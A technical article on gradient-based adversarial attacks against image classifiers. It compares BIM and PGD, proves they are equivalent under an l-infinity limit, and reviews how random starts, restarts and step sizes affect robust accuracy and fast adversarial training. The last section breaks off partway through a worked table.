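Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced that attack, which they called SLIDE, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. At each step it selects the pixels whose gradients are largest in absolute value, for example the top 1%, and moves them all by the same amount in the direction of their gradients' signs. It skips pixels already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range. On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than PGD with the steepest ℓ₁ step.

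Croce and Hein showed that the pixel range partly justifies changing many pixels. They used ε = 12, and one pixel can't use up that allowance because it can change by at most 1. The steepest direction that respects the range changes the pixels in order of gradient size, largest first, and pushes each as far as it can go until the allowance runs out. If the image has random pixel values, each pixel can move 0.5 on average in the chosen direction, which suggests that about 24 pixels change. The exact average is 24.7 pixels.

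Their remedy, ℓ₁-APGD, changes three things:

- It projects exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range. As in the ℓ₂ case, the calculation comes down to finding one number, which here is an amount to subtract from every change before clipping. Sorting the pixels makes this about as cheap as projecting onto the ball alone.
- It adjusts how many pixels move. The first steps change a fifth of all pixel values, and later steps change fewer, depending on how many pixels differ in the best image found so far.
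- It starts with a step size of ε and reduces it when the number of changed pixels stops falling.

A stronger variant of ℓ₁-APGD spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε and the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, then finishes in the permitted ball of radius ε. Croce and Hein ran this variant for 100 iterations on 12 CIFAR-10 models and compared it with five other white-box attacks. It produced the lowest robust accuracy on 11 of the models. On one model trained to resist ℓ₂ perturbations, accuracy was 32.3% under SLIDE and 27.1% under the variant. The exception was a model with severe gradient masking, which had 41.4% accuracy under the variant but 20.2% under an attack that uses no gradients.

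The choice of projection matters more here than under ℓ₂. Croce and Hein attribute this to the much larger radius, which leaves more of the ball outside the pixel range.

### The MNIST model that seemed robust under ℓ₂

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues also tested their networks with ℓ₂ PGD, although they had trained them only against ℓ∞ attacks. They reported that the MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" even at an ℓ₂ radius of 4.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Perturbations of that size can be large enough to confuse a person.

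The result was surprising because the network was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and the largest ℓ₂ ball that fits inside that ℓ∞ ball has a radius of 0.3. An ℓ₂ perturbation of length 1.5 can turn two black pixels completely white, a change that training never included.

A year later, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the released network with a wider set of methods in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. At an ℓ₂ radius of 1.5, its accuracy was 88% under an ℓ₂ version of BIM, which they treat as another name for PGD, and 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the clean image, keeping only changes that leave it misclassified.

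Mądry and colleagues' plot also implied that the median size of the smallest successful perturbation was above 5, but the Boundary Attack achieved 1.4. For an undefended network, the best figure from all of Schott and colleagues' ℓ₂ attacks was 1.1. Most of the apparent ℓ₂ robustness had therefore come from the weakness of the attack used for the plot.

Tramèr and Boneh found the same gap in a network they trained themselves with the same architecture. At radius 2, its accuracy was 78.1% under ℓ₂ PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. They traced the cause to the first layer, where training had produced filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black background with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attack limited to 0.3 cannot push them over the threshold, so the filters provide real protection against it. An ℓ₂ attack can push a few pixels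 well past the threshold, but the filter's slope is zero below it, so the gradient gives almost no information about which pixels to change.

The failure depended on the network as well as the attack. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network directly against ℓ₂ PGD, its accuracy at radius 2 was 74.7% under PGD and 81.7% under the Boundary Attack, so PGD was the stronger attack. They also didn't see the same failure when they tested an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network under ℓ₁. SLIDE reduced that network's accuracy to 19.4%, while an attack without gradients reduced it only to 52.7%.

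## Is PGD the same algorithm as the Basic Iterative Method?

Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) use the same update, so they produce identical images if they also share a starting point and all other settings. Both names remain in use mainly because most authors now call the attack "BIM" when it starts at the clean image and "PGD" when it starts at a random point near it.

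### How Kurakin and colleagues defined BIM

Kurakin and colleagues worked with images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. BIM starts at the clean image, x⁰ = x, and repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

If uᵢ is a pixel value after the sign step, the clip replaces it with

min(255, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, uᵢ))

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 252, ε is 8, and the sign step has moved the pixel to 256. The inner maximum of 0, 244 and 256 is 256. The outer minimum of 255, 260 and 256 is 255, so the clipped pixel value is 255.

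Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which comes to 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule heuristically, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the ball but few enough to limit the computation. It leaves few spare steps. At ε = 8, a pixel needs eight of the ten steps to reach its limit, so it can still get there after one step in the wrong direction, but not after two. They observed that the iterative attacks did not always end on the edge of the ball.

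Because α, ε and the clean pixel values are all whole numbers, every image BIM produces is a valid 8-bit image that software can save without rounding. This suited the experiment, in which Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. BIM did worse than FGSM in this experiment. Among images made with ε = 16 that had confidently fooled the network before printing, the network correctly classified 60.0% of BIM's from the photograph, against 5.1% of FGSM's. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that BIM's subtler perturbations were easier to destroy.

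### What Mądry and colleagues claimed

Mądry and colleagues do not use the name BIM. They write FGSMᵏ for the multi-step version of FGSM and call it "essentially projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss function". For this method they cite *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio wrote after the paper that introduced BIM.

In that later paper, Kurakin and colleagues repeat BIM's update and settings, but they define the clip with only the limits xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, omitting the pixel limits 0 and 255. Mądry and colleagues' equation also uses just the ball as the permitted region. The two printed formulas therefore agree, provided the gradient in the second is taken at the current point. They also agree if both include the pixel range, as implementations normally do.

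The sign-based PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran is exactly equivalent to the Basic Iterative Method. The word "essentially" is needed only if PGD means the textbook method, which steps along the raw gradient.

### The proof

The proof has two parts. The first shows that BIM's clip is a projection, and the second follows the two attacks step by step.

For each pixel, let lᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ε) and hᵢ = min(255, xᵢ + ε). These are the lowest and highest values that satisfy both the ball and the pixel range. BIM's clip can then be written as

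min(hᵢ, max(lᵢ, uᵢ))

As shown earlier, clipping to these combined limits is the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range.

Suppose that BIM and PGD have reached the same image xᵗ after t steps. They compute the gradient of the same loss at the same point, so they get the same signs. They add the same α times those signs to xᵗ, so they get the same u. They then project u onto the same region, and since the projection is unique, they get the same xᵗ⁺¹. So if both attacks start at the same image, they produce the same image after every step.

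The argument holds for a loss of any shape, as long as both programs assign the same slope to a ReLU unit whose input is exactly zero, where the true slope is undefined.

Two runs that share a start always produce identical images. Runs with different starts can too, because the same reasoning applies from any point where they meet. For example, if the gradient has the same nonzero signs throughout the permitted region, every start leads to the same corner, given enough steps.

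### What happens when a setting differs

The one-pixel loss from earlier sections, 0.68 + 0.02δ − 0.005δ² with ε = 8, shows how much the other settings matter. The model misclassifies the image when the loss is above 0.693. At this ε, BIM starts at δ = 0 and takes 10 steps with α = 1.

| Change to BIM's settings | Final δ | Final loss | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.700 | Yes |
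| Start at δ = −3.5 | 2.5 | 0.699 | Yes |
| α = 3 | 0 | 0.680 | No |
| α = 3 and 9 steps | 3 | 0.695 | Yes |
| Raw gradient instead of its sign | 0.19 | 0.684 | No |

With α = 3, the attack jumps back and forth between δ = 0 and δ = 3, so it succeeds after an odd number of steps and fails after an even number. The outcome also depends on which image the attack returns. A program that stops at the first misclassified image would succeed here after one step, but one that returns only the last image would fail after ten. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo and colleagues check for success after every step. They note that the standard PGD code in the CleverHans, Foolbox and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox libraries does not.

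Changing the starting point makes little difference here because this loss has a single peak. Suppose the loss is instead 0.5 + 0.003(δ + 1)², which is lowest at δ = −1 and rises on both sides. BIM climbs from 0 to 8, where the loss is 0.743 and the model is wrong. A run that starts at δ = −3 moves the other way, to −8, where the loss is only 0.647 and the model is still right. A random start can also succeed when BIM fails. On the MAX-CUT network, for example, an attack that starts at the grey image never moves.

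Only an attack with random starts can benefit from restarts. BIM has no random element, so running it again repeats the same steps.

The choice of label can change the attack even when the loss formula is the same. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples could learn to recognise the correct class from the perturbation itself, an effect they called label leaking. They recommended computing the loss with the model's predicted label instead of the true one. CleverHans uses the predicted label when the user doesn't supply one.

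The true and predicted labels differ only for images that the model gets wrong. On such an image, an attack on the predicted label pushes the model away from its wrong answer and may lead it to the correct one. In a two-class model, the gradients for the two labels have opposite signs at every pixel, so the two attacks take their first steps in opposite directions. Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting these images as errors and attacking only the rest. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, so it gives little reason to avoid true labels in BIM or PGD.

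Changing the loss function can also reverse the direction of a step. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which depends on the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Brightening a pixel by one unit raises the first class's score by 1 relative to the correct class and lowers the second's by 2. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1, so BIM darkens the pixel. Carlini and Wagner's loss includes only the first of the two wrong classes, so PGD with that loss brightens the pixel.

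If a program enforces the pixel range only after the last step, it may compute earlier gradients on images with invalid pixel values, such as 260 when the maximum is 255. This can change how the other pixels are updated, and clipping at the end does not undo those changes.

The units of ε also matter. Many networks subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation before classifying an image. SecML-Torch's PGD tutorial uses a standard deviation of 0.2023 for the red channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack applied ε = 8/255 after this normalisation, it could change a red value by only 1.6 levels out of 255 instead of 8. The tutorial avoids this by making the normalisation part of the model, so that ε applies to the original pixels.

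Some models add random noise whenever they classify an image. Their gradient at a given point varies between runs, so even two runs of BIM can differ. Rounding errors can also make two runs differ, because they can flip the sign of a gradient component near zero, which changes the step in that component by 2α.

SecML-Torch's tutorial runs the same ℓ∞ attack on five images through three implementations, always starting from the clean image. In the untargeted version, Foolbox fooled the model on four images and the other two implementations on all five. In the targeted version, Foolbox made the model predict "dog" for only one image, while the other two did so for all five. Rounding is unlikely to explain the targeted gap. The implementations probably handle some setting differently, although the tutorial does not investigate the cause.

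### The original settings

The original experiments with BIM and PGD differed in several of these settings at once.

| | BIM on ImageNet | PGD on MNIST | PGD on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Clean image | Random point in the ball | Random point in the ball |
| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 255 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 |
| ε | 2 to 16 in most experiments | 0.3 | 8 |
| α | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
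| Steps | 10 at ε = 8 | 40 in training, up to 100 in tests | 7 in training, up to 20 in tests |
| α × steps ÷ ε | 1.25 at ε = 8 | 1.33 in training | 1.75 in training |

The last row gives the furthest a pixel can travel, as a multiple of ε. BIM's rule for the number of steps suits a start from the clean image, where every pixel is at most ε from either limit. From a random start, a pixel may be up to 2ε from the limit its gradient points towards. If the gradient always pushes a pixel the same way and its starting value is uniformly random, BIM's ten steps at ε = 8 would leave it short of its limit 37.5% of the time. The CIFAR-10 training settings would leave it short 12.5% of the time. Someone who adds a random start to BIM may therefore also need more steps.

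These differences make it hard to interpret a comparison between "BIM" and "PGD" that uses each method's original settings. A gap in robust accuracy could come from the starting point, the step size or the number of steps. To isolate the effect of the starting point, the experimenter has to hold the other settings fixed.

### How papers and libraries use the names

Attack libraries generally treat the two methods as one algorithm. CleverHans has a single class for both, with a switch called `rand_init` that turns the random start on or off. According to the documentation, the attack is BIM with the switch off and the attack of Mądry and colleagues with it on. The class also accepts an ℓ₂ limit, so with the switch off it can run an ℓ₂ attack that the documentation calls BIM, though Kurakin and colleagues never defined one. Another setting controls the size of the region the random start is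 drawn from, which need not be the full ball.

An earlier version of the library had separate classes for the two attacks. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, later revised), described the PGD class as sharing many of BIM's parameters, with an extra option for an initial random perturbation. They also described the method Mądry and colleagues used for training on MNIST as BIM applied to random starting points. Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of BIM's inventors, co-wrote the report.

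In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe a library that implements BIM as a special case of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit and no random start. However, they call PGD's projection back onto the ball at each iteration the "main difference" between the attacks, even though their own description of BIM includes the same projection. They also describe the original BIM as targeting the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues called that attack the iterative least-likely class method and defined BIM as untargeted.

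Recent papers mostly distinguish the methods by their starting points:

- *Rethinking PGD Attack* gives random initialisation as the only difference.
- *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) defines PGD as a uniformly random start followed by BIM's update.
- *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) draws the same distinction and gives I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM, as another name for BIM.
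- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls PGD "essentially a multi-step BIM" with a random start, although BIM already has multiple steps.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, describes BIM as a special case of PGD without a random start "or explicit projection steps". The second of these differences does not hold for the ℓ∞ attacks the paper defines, because its formula for BIM includes a clip at every step, which is the projection by the proof above.

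Doldo and colleagues use the names differently, calling an attack that starts from a perturbation of zero and keeps a constant step size "the simplest form of PGD". Their own algorithm also starts from zero and, apart from its rules for stopping early, is BIM. SecML-Torch's tutorial likewise uses a class called PGD with the random start turned off.

There is a good case for this broader usage. Mądry and colleagues introduce PGD as an update rule, without mentioning where it starts. They later describe the attack they used for training as projected gradient descent "starting from a random perturbation", which would be redundant if PGD already implied a random start. BIM is one kind of ℓ∞ PGD in the broader sense, but a separate attack in the narrower sense, which is more common in recent papers. The name PGD therefore does not reliably indicate a random start, although BIM usually means that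 the attack starts from the clean input.

### Who came first?

The projected gradient method had been used in optimisation for decades before anyone used it to attack a neural network, and Mądry and colleagues do not claim to have invented it.

Its use against classifiers also predates BIM. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first published at a conference in 2013, described an attack on any classifier with a differentiable score. The attacker tries to minimise the score for the "malicious" class while staying within a maximum distance of the original sample. Their algorithm starts at that sample and repeats these steps:

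1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance against the gradient.
3. If the new point is too far from the original, project it onto the boundary of the permitted region.

This has the same structure as PGD with a zero start, and it uses a fixed step length, as the ℓ₂ version of PGD does. The paper also sets a fixed limit on the perturbation, for much the same reason that later researchers did. It argues that an attack which barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to defeat by adjusting the threshold, so the attacker should aim for a confident error within the limit.

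They tested the attack on two tasks. In one, they made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, using up to 500 steps with an ℓ₁ limit and pixel values kept between 0 and 1. In the other, they disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords, since removing content could break the file. A linear classifier almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions.

The neural networks in the PDF experiment seemed much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of the networks' output, where the gradient was so close to zero that the attack stopped after a few steps. This is an early example of what researchers now call gradient masking. Adding a term that drew the attack towards known harmless files gave it a direction to follow and made it more successful.

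The 2013 attack belongs to the same family as BIM, but the equivalence proof does not apply to it because the two attacks differ in three details. The 2013 attack descends a classifier's score instead of ascending the cross-entropy loss, uses the gradient's direction instead of its signs, and was tested with a limit on the ℓ₁ distance instead of the ℓ∞ distance.

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) complained that researchers working on deep networks had "independently re-discovered" iterative attacks based on projected gradients. Biggio's 2022 course slides, *Evasion Attacks*, label the 2013 attack "Projected gradient descent". The original paper called it a gradient-descent evasion attack, so the label is retrospective but accurate. SecML-Torch's tutorial cites the 2013 paper for the constrained problem and Mądry and colleagues for PGD.

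Kurakin and colleagues introduced the version that became standard for images, which takes repeated sign steps and limits the change to each pixel separately. They derived it from FGSM and ran it on a large ImageNet classifier. Some later accounts omit their work. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for example, credits Mądry and colleagues with generalising FGSM to an iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues had done the year before.

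Mądry and colleagues contributed relatively little to the update. They identified it as a method for solving the inner maximisation, ran it from many random starts to study the loss, and trained networks that resisted the attack. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterative examples, without success. It is fair to say that Mądry and colleagues "introduced PGD" if that means the name and the attack's role in robust training, but not if it means the algorithm.

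### What a paper should report

Neither name specifies an attack completely. A description that another researcher could reproduce needs to include:

- the norm, ε and the pixel scale, and whether ε applies before or after normalisation
- the starting point, including the distribution and size of any random start, and the number of restarts
- the step size and the number of steps
- the loss, and whether it uses the true or the predicted label
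- which image the attack returns: the last, the first that the model misclassifies, or the one with the highest loss
- the software and its version.

Most of this fits in one sentence: "ℓ∞ PGD with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 steps, from one uniformly random start in the full ball, using cross-entropy with true labels and returning the last image." If the attack starts from the clean image instead, the sentence describes BIM, whatever the attack is called.

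Papernot and colleagues asked users of CleverHans to report the version number along with the attack's settings, because a bug fix can change a benchmark result. Publishing the code also helps readers catch mistakes in the description. For example, the text of SecML-Torch's tutorial gives 10 steps for its untargeted attack, but the code runs 5.

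## What does starting from a random point change?

In the cases researchers have tested directly, a single random start makes little difference to an attack with several steps. But repeating the attack from many random points can lower robust accuracy by several percentage points. The starting point matters most when training a network on one-step attacks, where it can determine whether the network gains any robustness.

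These effects come from different uses of randomness:

- A single random start moves the beginning of one run from the clean image to a random point of the ball.
- With restarts, an evaluator attacks the same image several times and counts the model as wrong if any run succeeds.
- In training, the attack draws a fresh start each time an image comes up again, normally once per epoch (one pass through the training set).

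### How far a pixel can travel

The usual ℓ∞ random start adds a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε to each pixel value, so some pixels begin too far from the limit that their gradient points towards. With the CIFAR-10 training settings of Mądry and colleagues, 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, 12.5% of pixels fall short, as noted earlier, if we leave the pixel range aside. A pixel that starts at −8, for example, gets only to +6. In general, the share of starts that cannot reach a given limit in T steps of size α is

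1 − Tα/(2ε)

or zero if Tα is at least 2ε. For the MNIST training settings, 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, the share is one third. A zero start can reach the limit in both cases.

The shortfall has little effect on CIFAR-10, because even the worst-placed pixels get three quarters of the way from the clean value to the limit. If the loss is linear, a random start raises it on average 98.4% as much as a zero start does. The figure for MNIST is 88.9%, but the limited range of pixel values makes the actual shortfall smaller. Most MNIST pixels are black, and if the program clips the random start to the pixel range, a black pixel starts between 0 and 0.3 and can always reach the limit in 40 steps. In the tests that lowered accuracy most, Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST, enough to cross the whole ball from any starting point.

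### One run from each start

Appendix B of *Rethinking PGD Attack* compares random and zero starts. Yang and colleagues attacked a robust ResNet-18, a common medium-sized image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 test set with 7 steps and ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy was 43.2% from a random start and 43.27% from a zero start.

The difference is about 7 images out of 10,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD benefits from a random start, but they report no spread for these two figures in the appendix. In their main experiments on four CIFAR-10 models at the same ε, PGD's standard deviation over five runs was between 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points, so a gap of 0.07 points is barely distinguishable from chance. Adding one more step had a larger effect, since going from six steps to seven lowered accuracy by 0.24 points. When they replaced the sign step with a raw gradient step, the zero start did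 better, lowering accuracy to 44.49%, compared with 44.65% for the random start.

This result comes from one adversarially trained model, attacked with one ε and one number of steps, so it is weak evidence about other models or attack settings. The starting point should matter more for a model whose gradient is zero or misleading at the clean image. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size by grid search, but they do not report in the appendix whether they did so separately for each start.

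Moving to a random starting point lowers accuracy only slightly, and the gradient steps that follow cause almost all of the damage. In another of the paper's experiments, on eleven robust models, accuracy was between 0.02 and 2.2 percentage points lower at the random starting points than on the clean images.

### Many restarts

Restarts can only lower robust accuracy, because an image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. If each run has a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example for a particular image, twenty independent runs have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Restarts don't help on images where no starting point leads to an adversarial example, so their benefit depends on how many images are vulnerable from only a few starting points.

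The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had a fair number of such images:

| Steps | Accuracy after 1 run | Accuracy after 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

At either number of steps, running the attack 20 times instead of once made the network misclassify at least 250 more of the 10,000 test images. The 20 shorter runs also caused more errors than one longer run, but they needed 800 gradient computations per image instead of 100.

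The effect was much smaller on ImageNet. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) attacked four robust networks with 50 steps, and increasing the number of runs from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.14 points. For some less robust networks in the same paper, accuracy fell by up to 1.1 points.

The most extensive test is in an appendix to *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019). It used a CIFAR-10 network that had first been trained on adversarial examples made from small ImageNet pictures. Without restarts, the network's robust accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps and 57.2% under 100 steps. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and its accuracy was 52.9%.

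Mosbach used only 1,000 of the test images, so the restarts may not account for the whole 4.3-point gap. If the images were a random sample, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the restarts' effect is uncertain. The attack took up to 100,000 gradient computations per image. Adding steps to a single run had only a small effect and did not reveal the drop.

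### Making the starts more different

Plain restarts can waste computation by finding much the same result each time. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs insensitive to small changes in the image, so the outputs can be almost the same at different random points in the ball.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much random starts differ on a robust CIFAR-10 network. The average ℓ₂ distance between two starts was 1.42, as the formula for independent uniform points predicts. But the average distance between the network's class scores at the two points was only 0.38, and the loss gradients there had a cosine similarity of 0.90. The runs were therefore likely to climb in similar directions.

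Their remedy is to spread out the starts according to the network's outputs:

1. Choose a random point in the ball.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
3. Take two projected sign steps of size ε that increase the weighted sum of the class scores.
4. Run PGD from the resulting image, and draw new weights for the next restart.

The weights might, for example, push the scores for "cat" and "truck" up and the score for "ship" down, whatever the correct class is. This sends each restart towards a different combination of outputs. The average distance between the class scores at two starts rose from 0.38 to 6.41, and the cosine similarity of the gradients fell to 0.67. The extra steps take two gradient computations per run, a tenth as many as a 20-step attack.

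Such starts often lie near the edge of the ball, so the attack needs enough steps to cross to the other side. With ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, seven steps would be too few, but Tashiro and colleagues used 20, which is ample.

They tested six published defences on CIFAR-10, using the margin between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class as the loss. Twenty plain restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points compared with a single run. Twenty diversified restarts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. Accuracy fell most for a defence called feature scattering, from 59.7% after one run to 56.5% after 20 plain restarts and 39.5% after 20 diversified ones.

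For most robust networks, the gain was smaller. With 20 restarts, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group was 46.0% under plain starts and 44.3% under diversified starts. For an MNIST network from the same group, the figures were 90.3% and 90.1%. Diversified starts also need a few restarts before they help. On the network that Tashiro and colleagues trained themselves, the first diversified run was weaker than the first plain run, but with further restarts the diversified attack soon became stronger.

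### A fresh start in every epoch

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several restarts on each training batch, because the attack starts from a new random point each time an image reappears. With one run per epoch, each image gets 200 random starts over 200 epochs. This requires less computation per training step than running several restarts, but it is not equivalent to 200 restarts against one network, since the weights change between epochs.

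The changing weights also mean that a zero start produces different adversarial examples from epoch to epoch. A random start may therefore be unnecessary when the attack takes several steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion left it out of their multi-step training in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* because it gave no improvement on the datasets they tested. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with 10 steps from the clean image, which the usual naming convention calls BIM, and it had a robust accuracy of 50.5% at ε = 8/255 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

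### Why one-step training is different

Multi-step training is slow because each update of the weights needs several gradient computations for the attack. Training on FGSM examples needs only one, but it often fails suddenly. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under PGD falls to about zero, often within a single epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high.

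In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the collapse happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This is the same kind of gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues found in the ImageNet network trained on one-step examples.

Wong and colleagues found that a random start could prevent the collapse. They added uniform noise to the image, took one sign step from there and clipped the result to the ball. Their CIFAR-10 networks, trained for 30 epochs with ε = 8/255, had these accuracies under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

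| Start of the training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |

The best of these networks took 12 minutes to train. Wong and colleagues described the method as equally effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under a weaker attack. But 7-step PGD training with the same speedup techniques reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, more than four points higher than the faster method.

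The type of random start also mattered. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier proposed moving each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction and then taking an FGSM step of ε/2, which left each pixel at its clean value or at one of its limits. Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks this way. Their average robust accuracy was 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed badly. With a uniform start and a full-size FGSM step, the average was 86.2% and the standard deviation was 0.75 points.

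### Is it the randomness that helps?

Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples need to cover the whole ball. FGSM started from the clean image produces almost only corners of the ball, so the network might learn to resist only those. As evidence, they found that PGD's perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie further inside the ball than those against a robust one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by moving every training example generated by 10-step PGD to a corner. The resulting networks had a robust accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD. Training on corners alone can therefore make a network robust, provided the attack finds suitable ones.

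They argued instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. The reach calculation shows by how much. With one step of 1.25ε, the size Wong and colleagues recommended, 37.5% of pixels stop short of the limit, spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. The other 62.5% reach it. The average squared change is then

0.625ε² + 0.375 × 0.4375ε² ≈ 0.789ε²

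where 0.4375ε² is the average square of a number spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. The square root is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. With a step of 2ε, every pixel reaches its limit, and the perturbation is as long as FGSM's. That is the setting in which the random start failed in the table above.

If a random start helps only by reducing the perturbation's length, a shorter step from the clean image should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7/255, stopping training before any collapse, and got 45.4% robust accuracy. A random start with a step of 10/255 gave 45.6%, and full-size FGSM from the clean image gave 36.4%.

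The random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. To address the cause more directly, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss. It penalizes any difference in direction between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This prevented the collapse even at 16/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

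Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, explain the benefit differently. They found that without a random start, FGSM's step could leave the loss lower than on the clean image, as in the one-pixel example where FGSM overshoots the peak. They argue that random starts in effect average the loss over nearby points, and that the resulting smoother function allows a larger step. They see the shorter-perturbation explanation as a special case of theirs.

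*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead emphasises recovery. In its experiments, a network trained by FGSM from the clean image repeatedly lost its robustness, but a few batches of PGD training restored it each time. A network trained by FGSM with random starts and no PGD batches lost its robustness permanently after about 15,000 batches.

Later results suggest that perturbation length is not the whole explanation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign until only the added noise remained, and found that the noise alone prevented the collapse. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes another successful method, N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and omits the clipping. For a given step size, these changes would normally make the perturbation longer.

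Random starts do not reliably prevent the collapse. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks with the recommended step size. The best reached a robust accuracy of 46.3%, but the average was 42.1% because many runs failed. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with random starts collapsed after 3 epochs, while training from the clean image did not. They did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

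Much of the later work chooses starting points more deliberately. According to You and Lee, one group of methods stores each image's perturbation from the previous epoch and starts the next attack from it. Another group trains a second network to generate a starting point for each image, and a third saves memory by sharing a small set of perturbations among all images. A stored perturbation lets a one-step attack build on gradients from earlier epochs, much as PGD builds on earlier steps.

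## How do step size and number of steps affect PGD?

PGD runs out of iterations before it reaches the edge of the ball if its steps are too short, and it can jump back and forth over the best image indefinitely if they are too long. Extra iterations solve only the first problem. In most published comparisons, a better rule for choosing steps lowers a robust model's accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but a poor choice of step size can make PGD weaker than FGSM.

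### Why sign steps may never settle

A sign step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by α, however close the pixel is to its best value, so the earlier one-pixel attack with α = 3 kept jumping across the peak.

The same can happen on the edge of the ball, with some pixels at their limits and others still jumping. Suppose a two-class model's loss depends on two pixels as

0.775 − 30[(δ₁ − 0.15)² + (δ₂ − 0.02)²]

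with ε = 0.10. The peak at (0.15, 0.02) lies outside the ball. The best permitted perturbation is (0.10, 0.02), where the loss is 0.700, just above the misclassification threshold of 0.693. PGD with a zero start and α = 0.04 never finds it:

| Iteration | Perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.088 |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.400 |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | 0.616 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.688 |
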